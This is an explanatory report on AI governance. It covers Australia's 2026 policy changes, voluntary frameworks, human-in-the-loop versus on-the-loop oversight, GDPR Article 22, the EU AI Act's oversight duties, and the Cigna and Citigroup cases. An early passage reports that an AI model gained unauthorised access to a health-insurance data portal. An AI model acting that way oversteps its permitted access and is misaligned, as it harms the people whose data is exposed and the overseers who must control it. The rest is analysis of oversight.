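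Policy changed again on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes this as a shift from the plan's preference for voluntary guidance. The standards would place strict requirements on large data centres and strengthen artists' rights. They may also cover responsible use of AI, but their scope is unsettled. On 20 July the government listed its consumer priorities, including a digital duty of care for AI companies, privacy reform and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

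A security incident then brought binding rules for frontier developers closer. In June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, the day Albanese announced the safeguards for frontier companies. Two of the recommendations were to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches, Xinhua reports.

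Later that month a parliamentary committee on AI made more than 40 recommendations, including a safety regulator like the one Albanese had announced. None is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

None of these announcements revives the 2024 proposal, so the position of hospitals and banks that only deploy AI has not changed since the National AI Plan. The standards bill could change it, depending on what it requires of deployers.

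### The case for leaving frameworks voluntary

The issues in the Australian dispute also arise in other countries. Supporters of voluntary frameworks generally argue that technology changes faster than legislation, that existing law already covers AI, that firms have their own reasons to comply, and that organisations follow flexible rules better than rigid ones.

Colorado is good evidence for the claim about speed. Its legislators passed a detailed law in 2024 and replaced it before any deployer had to comply. ADM+S points out that the European Union is also struggling to implement its rules for high-risk uses. NIST and the Australian government can revise their guidance without going through a legislature.

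But fast change also makes waiting riskier. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. Legislators also don't have to describe the technology in law. They can set a lasting duty, such as testing a tool on the patients it will serve, and leave the method to standards that experts update. I think this decisively shows that detailed statutes are not the only alternative to voluntary frameworks.

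 The usual reply is that broad, lasting duties already exist in the law of negligence, discrimination and consumer protection.

That reply depends on existing law working well in practice, and in September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that it does not. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the existing framework is ill-equipped to prevent or respond to a range of harms, and the committee wants a new AI bill and a single regulator. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists a lack of transparency, the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm, and the limits of human oversight among the problems. A rejected loan applicant may have a good discrimination claim but never bring it because she doesn't know that software scored her or how it scored other people.

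Defenders can answer that legislators should fix the specific gap, for example with a duty to tell applicants about the software. Their case is stronger in healthcare and finance than elsewhere. A bank examiner can ask for the lending model and its results without waiting for an applicant to complain, while an online shop may have no such examiner. But the examiner still has to look at the results and know what a good result would be.

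### Whether firms comply

Firms may follow a voluntary framework to avoid lawsuits, win contracts and keep customers. One objection is that these incentives often reward the appearance of compliance, since the people harmed by a bad tool can seldom see how the firm tested it. Surveys and audits offer some evidence on whether firms actually comply.

In the Responsible AI Index, far more Australian respondents endorsed ethical AI than practised it, but the index relies on what organisations report about themselves, and regulators can see more. For *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission examined 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, insurers and other licensed firms. Nearly half the firms had no policies that considered consumer fairness or bias. The sample is small, but these firms had compliance departments and a regulator asking questions, so smaller businesses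 are unlikely to do better.

American hospitals show a similar gap between using AI and checking it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed survey answers from 2,425 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate their models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias. The answers date from 2023, and a hospital could say yes after a minimal evaluation. Still, more than a third of the hospitals using predictive models did not report even the basic local accuracy test that most frameworks recommend.

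Public promises do not guarantee compliance either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 AI companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their commitments. The average score was a little over half the available marks, and 11 companies scored zero on securing their model weights, the numerical values that make a trained model work. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a serious weakness in a public commitment.

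These figures don't show that binding rules would do better, because a binding rule that an authority can't check may achieve no more than a voluntary one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The law lets employers decide whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, and nobody can easily find out which employers are breaking the law.

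New York's experience gives some support to the claim that firms follow flexible rules better, because employers there had a strong incentive to decide that a rigid rule did not apply to them. A flexible framework gives them less reason to do so. It may also be all that a small firm can manage. Dynamic Business reports that the Australian parliamentary committee found limited capacity and money were holding smaller businesses back from using AI. But flexibility makes compliance easier partly by making it mean less. When a framework requires only "appropriate" training, a high compliance rate is weak evidence that anyone learned to catch the software's errors.

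On this evidence, voluntary frameworks are useful for organisations that already want to govern AI well, but unreliable for those that do not. Whether a framework is enough for a hospital or a bank depends on what it requires and who checks compliance.

### Five suitability tests

The following five questions test whether a framework is adequate in a particular setting. A framework that is adequate for a shop's stock-ordering tool may not be adequate for a tool that reads cancer scans.

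| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the framework deal with the systems the organisation uses and the harms they can cause? | It covers every consequential use, including tools inside purchased software. | A harmful use falls outside its definitions or its risk screening. |
| Specificity | Does it tell people what to do? | Two competent managers would read a requirement and take much the same action, or would each have to set and justify a measurable threshold. | Very different actions could all count as "appropriate". |
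| Verifiability | Can an outsider check whether the organisation does it? | Records and test results show whether the control works. | The outsider can confirm only that a policy exists. |
| Consequence | Does anything happen if the organisation does not do it? | Someone with power over the organisation, such as a regulator, accreditor or major customer, will find out and act. | The organisation can ignore the framework at no cost. |
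| Fit with binding duties | Does following it help the organisation obey the law? | Its practices produce the decisions, reasons and records that the law requires. | An organisation could follow it fully and still breach a legal duty it never mentions. |

A framework can be enough even if it fails some tests on its own, as long as someone fills the gaps. A hospital can set a missing threshold in its own procedure, and a bank's examiner can impose a consequence that the framework lacks. A hospital or bank that relies on a framework should be able to name who fills each gap.

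## Human in the loop, human on the loop and legal oversight duties

A framework that asks only for "a human in the loop" is not specific enough, because people use the phrase for very different arrangements. Computer scientists apply it both to someone who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. Their scheme also helps clarify what European law requires of a hospital or a bank.

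### Gates and switches

A person is in the loop if no output can take effect without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A radiologist who must sign every report is in the loop, because an unsigned report never reaches the patient's doctor.

A person is on the loop if the system produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them, or alter the process itself. For example, an analyst who watches a bank's software block suspicious card payments, and can unblock any of them, is on the loop. In both definitions, an output may be a score, a ranking or a recommendation as well as a final decision.

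A scale of automation from 2000 treats human in the loop and human on the loop as neighbouring levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves it. At level 6, the computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the kind of role the person has, because doing nothing blocks the suggestion at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

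The same person can be in the loop for one process and on the loop for another. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. It also brakes in an emergency, too fast for the driver to intervene. Similarly, the radiologist is in the loop for the report but not for the order of the queue, and the loan officer is in the loop only for applications between the bank's two thresholds. A bank that claims to have a human in the loop should therefore specify which outputs the claim covers.

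### Oversight during operation, afterwards and in advance

People can oversee an AI system at three points. In what Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight, a person watches the system and can intervene before a particular output takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews outputs later, perhaps from a weekly log, and changes how the system will treat future cases. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts, such as a rule that loan software may never refuse a mortgage by itself.

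Baum and Laux count limits on a system as anticipatory oversight only if the limits apply to a live system in a particular setting and people can revise them after seeing how it behaves. These conditions separate oversight from ordinary design choices, almost all of which also limit what a system will do. A threshold that the supplier fixed years ago and nobody can change would not qualify.

Only synchronous oversight can change the outcome for the patient or applicant concerned. A weekly audit may reveal that the heart clinic's referral tool underrates letters about women, and the hospital can then have it corrected, but too late for a woman who has already had a heart attack. But someone who sees one letter at a time may never notice the pattern. Limits set in advance protect every patient they cover, if somebody foresaw the problem. They may also be the only practical option for AI agents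 that act too fast for anyone to review each step.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank requires an officer to confirm every refusal, and she has confirmed all 6,000 so far. Baum and Laux accept that she is still a gate, because no refusal takes effect without her click. Their definition describes her position in the process, which she can occupy without exercising any judgement.

If a bank's software issues each refusal unless an officer vetoes it within sixty seconds, the officer is on the loop, even if she reads every case in time. She would be in the loop if the software instead cancelled each refusal she had not approved within sixty seconds. Her screen and workload could be the same under both rules. But if she is called away, the applicant receives an unchecked refusal under the veto rule, whereas the application waits under the approval rule.

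Batch review is harder to classify. Baum and Laux treat pre-release review as human on the loop and call it "synchronous with latency", because the reviewer can still intervene before the outputs take effect. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule that a mandatory sign-off is a gate. It seems better to classify batch review by its release mechanism. If a bank holds 200 letters until a reviewer releases them, she acts as a gate for all 200, even though she may have read only five. She acts as a switch if the letters go out at six o'clock unless she pulls one.

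Finally, a monitor may watch a system for a year and never intervene. She has not changed any output, but she may have provided real oversight if she would have stopped a bad one. A monitor who was asleep would leave the same log, but a hospital can tell the two apart by planting known errors, as in the heart clinic's test with old urgent letters.

### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

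An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A bank might therefore be able to refuse loans automatically and involve an officer only when an applicant objects.

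For health data, the organisation also needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital that let software alone decide which heart patients to see would have to meet these conditions.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement for Article 22, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The word "solely" in the article suggests that the test is whether a person took part, and Baum and Laux read this as requiring a gate. The officer who has confirmed 6,000 refusals might meet that test, but the guidelines reject such a lenient reading.

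In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency whose scores were in dispute. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner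 for the state of Hesse declined to act, so the woman went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role" in lending, calculating it already affected the applicant significantly.

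The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. Article 22 comes with a right to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, but SCHUFA would then not have to explain its score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the result depends on the process being examined. An officer at the bank may be a gate for the loan, but she has no part in producing the score. The judgment therefore makes it risky for a credit agency to rely on an officer at another company who nearly always follows its score.

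The Court did not specify how often officers must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. Its concern about a gap in legal protection is also weaker when a bank builds its own model, because the bank then has the information an applicant would need. A score that falls under Article 22 is not automatically illegal. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception.

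### AI Act Article 14: what an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text, in which Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do.

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
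|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | A radiologist knows that the scan tool is unreliable for children |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | She searches unmarked scans as carefully as marked ones |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A loan officer knows what risk of default a score of 620 represents |
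| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can approve an applicant with a low score |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or bring it safely to a halt | The hospital can return the scan queue to order of arrival |

An inspector can test items (d) and (e) fairly easily by asking someone to override an output or stop the system. The other three concern what the overseer knows and notices. Item (b) is probably the weakest, because a radiologist can be aware of automation bias and still miss a tumour. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives developers some discretion over how much to provide.

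Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes Article 14 as a duty of capability, since a person's presence is not enough if they cannot override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also points out that regulators mostly see procedure, such as who received training, which is poor evidence of capability. Bauer reports that, similarly, under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a developer could not take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn its output.

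Developers may themselves lack the information that overseers need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system that uses another company's general-purpose model. They warn that the deployer may struggle to maintain meaningful oversight if the model's supplier leaves gaps in what it discloses. The same problem could affect items (a) and (c) in a lending tool built on such a model.

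Baum and Laux conclude that legal oversight is an on-the-loop role, which a person fills only if prepared and able to monitor the system and substantially reduce its risks. This is narrower than the usual meaning of human oversight, which includes the radiologist's signature. It fits most of Article 14 but fits Article 14(5) less well. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which puts those people in the loop. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

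### AI Act Article 26: the deployer's duties

Article 14 mainly covers the product, and Article 26 covers the hospital or bank that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions for use but remain free to organise their own staff and resources. The article sets no minimum review time or limit on cases per reviewer, so in this respect it is no more specific than Australia's voluntary guidance.

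Other duties are easier to check. A deployer must:

- ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them, unless other law provides otherwise
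- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
- tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to make decisions about them or to assist in making them.

Banks and other financial institutions subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. They keep the logs with their existing financial records, and they still have to assign competent people to oversight.

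### When the high-risk duties start

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, the duties start on **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing creditworthiness, and on **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws include the EU's medical device rules, so the later date would apply to a scan tool that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment.

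Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a bank starts using a scoring model before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to the model only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, which may affect public hospitals.

The Commission may also limit some requirements for Annex I products, including Article 14, where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so a hospital cannot yet be sure whether its scan tool's oversight features will have to meet Article 14 or a corresponding rule for medical devices. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to hospitals and banks.

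### Can a good switch protect people better than a poor gate?

Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require. They start from the premise that a human check protects an applicant only if someone is likely to notice a wrong output and change it. A gate may not ensure this, as the officer with 6,000 confirmations shows. A person with enough preparation, information and authority can notice and correct wrong outputs without approving every one.

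For example, suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 40 of 1,000 applicants in a week. An officer who approves every refusal corrects none of these errors. A colleague whose approval isn't required, but who reviews the 100 most doubtful refusals before the letters go out and can stop any of them, might correct 15.

The best reply is that this compares a good switch with a bad gate. If the officer had her colleague's skill and authority, and enough time for every refusal, she might correct 30. If neither of them paid attention, the gate would still have one advantage, because refusals would wait whenever the officer was absent. Waiting is not always safer, though, especially for heart patients in a queue. Baum and Laux, citing the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation, acknowledge that the switch may also have the harder job, because a monitor has to stay alert with less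 practice and involvement than someone who takes part in each decision.

A person who can override an AI system may still lose the ability to judge independently of it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has come to assess danger by much the same patterns as the system. She can override any alert, but she may overlook the same patients the software misses.

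The reply does not defeat the argument, which is only that some switches are better than some gates. But it does mean that before a bank can use the argument to justify removing its loan officers, it needs evidence that the people who monitor the software will catch at least as many errors. A hospital or bank can also use both a gate and a switch. Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight when the person who approves outputs is also the only practical monitor. A hospital could keep the radiologist's signature on every report and have someone outside the department review missed tumours each month, with the power to suspend the tool.

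## When a human check is real, and who answers for the decision

A radiologist's signature on a report proves that she was part of the process, but not that she could have caught a mistake or that she tried. Whether her check protects the patient depends as much on her working conditions as on her place in the process.

### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Overseers can reliably reduce a risk only if some action would avert it and they know about both the risk and the action, are able to carry the action out, and want to.

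| Condition | What the overseer needs | How a loan officer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A real means of changing the system or its effects | She can add a comment to a refusal, but the letter goes out anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the system and the case to recognise a problem and know what to do | She sees a score but not the applicant's income or debts |
| Self-control | The ability to pay attention, decide and follow through | She is in the tenth hour of a monotonous shift |
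| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real. This standard seems lenient, since a nurse who can stop a hospital's triage software only by halting admissions will rarely do so.

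Time is missing from the list because it affects the other conditions. An overseer with only a few seconds may not understand the case, and one with only an instant to override an output may not act in time. But time is probably the best place for an organisation to start, because a bank can easily measure how long an officer spent on a file but can't observe whether she understood it.

Organisations often undermine fitting intentions without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both find the strongest candidates and watch the software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Similarly, an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. A rule that makes her answer for her decisions could therefore make her more careful, or it could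 just make her reluctant to override.

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence and the system's output also matters. A judge who reads a "high risk" score before the case file tends to notice the facts that fit the score. Reviewers can avoid this by forming their own view before they see the output, but that takes longer, and people tend to like systems less when they require it.

Checking every output may not work well either. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was prone to, or concentrating on borderline cases. This was a small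 study of people's impressions, so it doesn't show that selective checking catches more errors, but it suggests that exhaustive checking can reduce people's motivation to check carefully.

In healthcare, *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) draws a similar list from recent research: clinicians need knowledge, "cognitive space", authority to decide and an effective opportunity to intervene. Cognitive space matters as well as time, because a doctor with five minutes for a case may spend four of them answering other people's questions.

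None of these lists includes a number. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

### What data protection authorities look for

Data protection authorities have to apply similar conditions when they judge whether a decision was solely automated. The UK put the test into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Organisations must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

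Like the European guidelines of 2018, the AI guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls for a reviewer with authority and competence. The reviewer must also weigh the software's recommendation alongside other information. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. This could happen to a bank whose officer has confirmed all 6,000 refusals.

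Agreement alone is weak evidence of careful review, however. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it nearly as often as a careless one. The bank would need other evidence, such as the officer's notes, the time she took, or her response to planted errors.

A legal test of this kind also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate a person's involvement, because that involvement can take a decision outside the stricter rules. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, arguing that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without explaining what the human does. They expect most AI deployments to fall outside the "solely automated" category, and worry that the public will learn very little about what happens in them. The ICO's test addresses this worry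 only if someone applies it to actual records.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the health insurer Cigna had met this requirement. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

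The system, PXDX, compared the test or treatment on each claim with a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't on the list, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One recalled that it took about ten seconds to submit 50.

One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even working 40 hours a week with no other duties, the director would have had only about ten seconds for each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so Cigna would have needed far more doctors to review these claims properly. The former executive who developed the system acknowledged this, and thought hiring them would be inefficient.

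The doctors had the formal authority to decide but lacked nearly everything else they needed for a real check. Without the file, they had no way to know the facts of the case. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims didn't even show the patient's race or gender. The company also gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases, which gave them little incentive to slow down and disagree.

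Fast sign-off also changed which claims Cigna refused. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests, and the expense of a real review protected patients from having those claims refused. Once a refusal took a second, Cigna could profitably refuse small claims too. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

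Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor's reasoning suggests that opening a file is not enough if the reviewer has little reason to change the first decision.

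Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. But it declined to answer detailed questions, and former doctors confirmed that the numbers in the spreadsheet were denials. The Hospitalist reports that two members have sued the company in California over the system.

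The documents don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. PXDX seems to have been a fixed list rather than a model that learned from data, and such a list may be right most of the time. The reporting does show that the doctors' signatures were no evidence of whether a denial was right. Maryland's insurance regulator said that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

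### Citigroup: 711 warnings

A trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary had more time than Cigna's doctors, real authority and good reason to be careful, but the check still failed. The trader made the mistake, and the software, which was not AI, flagged it. The approval step could fail in the same way if the software made the mistake.

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created an order for 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

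The trader did check the total, but in a field that was wrong that morning because a data feed had failed. Without the feed, the software used −1 in place of the index's price of about $7,684, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the right total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the "soft" warnings with one click, and chose to override them. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion,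 or more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

The staff who monitored trading did no better. The team responsible was on leave, and its replacements failed to escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA found that the monitoring desk was understaffed and that one post had been vacant for a year.

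By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A broad index of European shares fell about 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

The same trader also found the error, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain it. Eleven minutes after the order went in, the trader opened a risk report, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back, found the mistake and cancelled the order within about four minutes. The trader had missed the error despite 711 warnings, but caught it after seeing one unexpected number in a separate system. An overseer seems more likely to notice an error when she knows what result to expect and can check it against a source that doesn't depend on the faulty one.

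Limits that nobody could override also worked better than warnings. "Hard" blocks on individual stocks stopped $248 billion of the order without requiring anyone to pay attention. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. A lender could set similar limits on AI, for example to prevent it from refusing anyone whose income data is missing. But hard limits work only for errors that someone can describe in advance. Cigna could not have used one to recognize that a particular patient's doctor had a good reason for a blood test.

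### Green's case against oversight policies

The legal scholar's usual response to a failed check is to demand a better one. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that the demand itself can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. The argument has four steps:

1. People often cannot oversee algorithms effectively.
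2. Policies that require human oversight assume that they can.
3. These policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and keep.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the vendor and the agency can escape accountability, and the blame moves to frontline staff.

The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) summarises an opinion article in which Green and a co-author extend Green's argument about governments to companies. The article warns both companies and policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to algorithmic harm.

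People can sometimes do the task, so it is too strong to claim that they never can. Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence, but they call the research mixed overall and cite studies in which operators did identify a system's errors. They also describe a promising design in which the software proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. The software proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose freely.

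Green's explanations also leave room for human oversight to improve. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green pointed to the tight schedules and large caseloads of the people who review banned Gmail accounts. An employer can change both, but better conditions cost money, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. The premise is sound if it is about the conditions under which most people actually review AI.

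Some policies clearly don't assume that just anyone can catch errors. The ICO expects reviewers to have competence and authority, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make effective oversight possible. But an organisation can usually satisfy such rules by describing its reviewers' training and powers, without measuring how many errors they catch. The rules still assume that trained people can catch errors, which is more plausible but needs evidence.

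The Cigna case is good evidence that a nominal check can keep a system in use. The company had used PXDX for more than a decade, and its lawyers approved the idea even though some executives doubted that such fast denials were legal. A doctor's signature made an automatic denial look like a medical decision. It is less clear what Cigna would have done without the legal requirement for a doctor. It might have reviewed claims properly, paid them, or denied them without a signature.

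There is also a case for keeping a system that people oversee badly. If the heart clinic's referral tool finds urgent patients faster than the clinic did before, withdrawing it because the nurse's check is weak could lead to deaths. This is a fair reply to Green, but the hospital would then have to justify the tool by its performance without the nurse, and could no longer cite her as the reason it is safe.

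Whether the claim about blame holds depends heavily on the law. In the Citigroup case, regulators identified the trader's input error as the immediate cause but fined the firm, because the rules they enforce require firms to have effective systems and controls. Where the law places the main duty on an individual professional, as it often does with doctors, an organisation can more easily blame the person who signed off.

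Green instead proposes institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight will work. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

Requiring evidence before adoption would reverse the usual order, in which an organisation installs the software and finds out later whether anyone can supervise it. Cigna, for example, would have struggled to show that a doctor can assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. But evidence from a trial may not hold on a busy ward, so a hospital would have to keep testing after adoption. Public approval is also slow, and it suits a welfare agency better than a private bank, which has trade secrets and no electorate. A bank's regulator or a hospital's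 accreditor could give approval instead. They would have the expertise, though not the same democratic legitimacy, and someone would have to give them the power to refuse.

### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

Oversight is the ability to change what a system does, and accountability is the obligation to explain what happened and accept the consequences. They often fall to different people. A junior analyst at a bank may be able to unblock a payment without being answerable for the bank's fraud software. The chief executive is answerable for that software, even if she has never used it.

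The most troubling case is a person who is held accountable for a decision they don't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technological system and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts concentrated on the serious mistakes they then made, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

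Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell fair blame from this kind. In their account, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight. The fourth, fitting intentions, separates a good overseer from one who could have acted but chose not to. If a bank gives an officer a bare score and five seconds to review it, she isn't morally responsible for failing to spot a wrong refusal, even if her job description says she is. The bank may be responsible, because it set the time limit.

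By this standard the Cigna doctors are a mixed case. They couldn't know which denials were wrong, but they knew they weren't reading the files and signed anyway. Calling them simply victims of the system would be too kind. Responsibility can be shared, so blaming the company doesn't excuse the doctors.

An organisation can create a moral crumple zone just by naming someone on a form as accountable for a system they can't control. If the head of outpatient services is named for the heart clinic's referral tool, but only a monthly committee can switch it off, she could spend weeks answering for harm she has no power to stop. The hospital should either let her switch the tool off or name someone who can.

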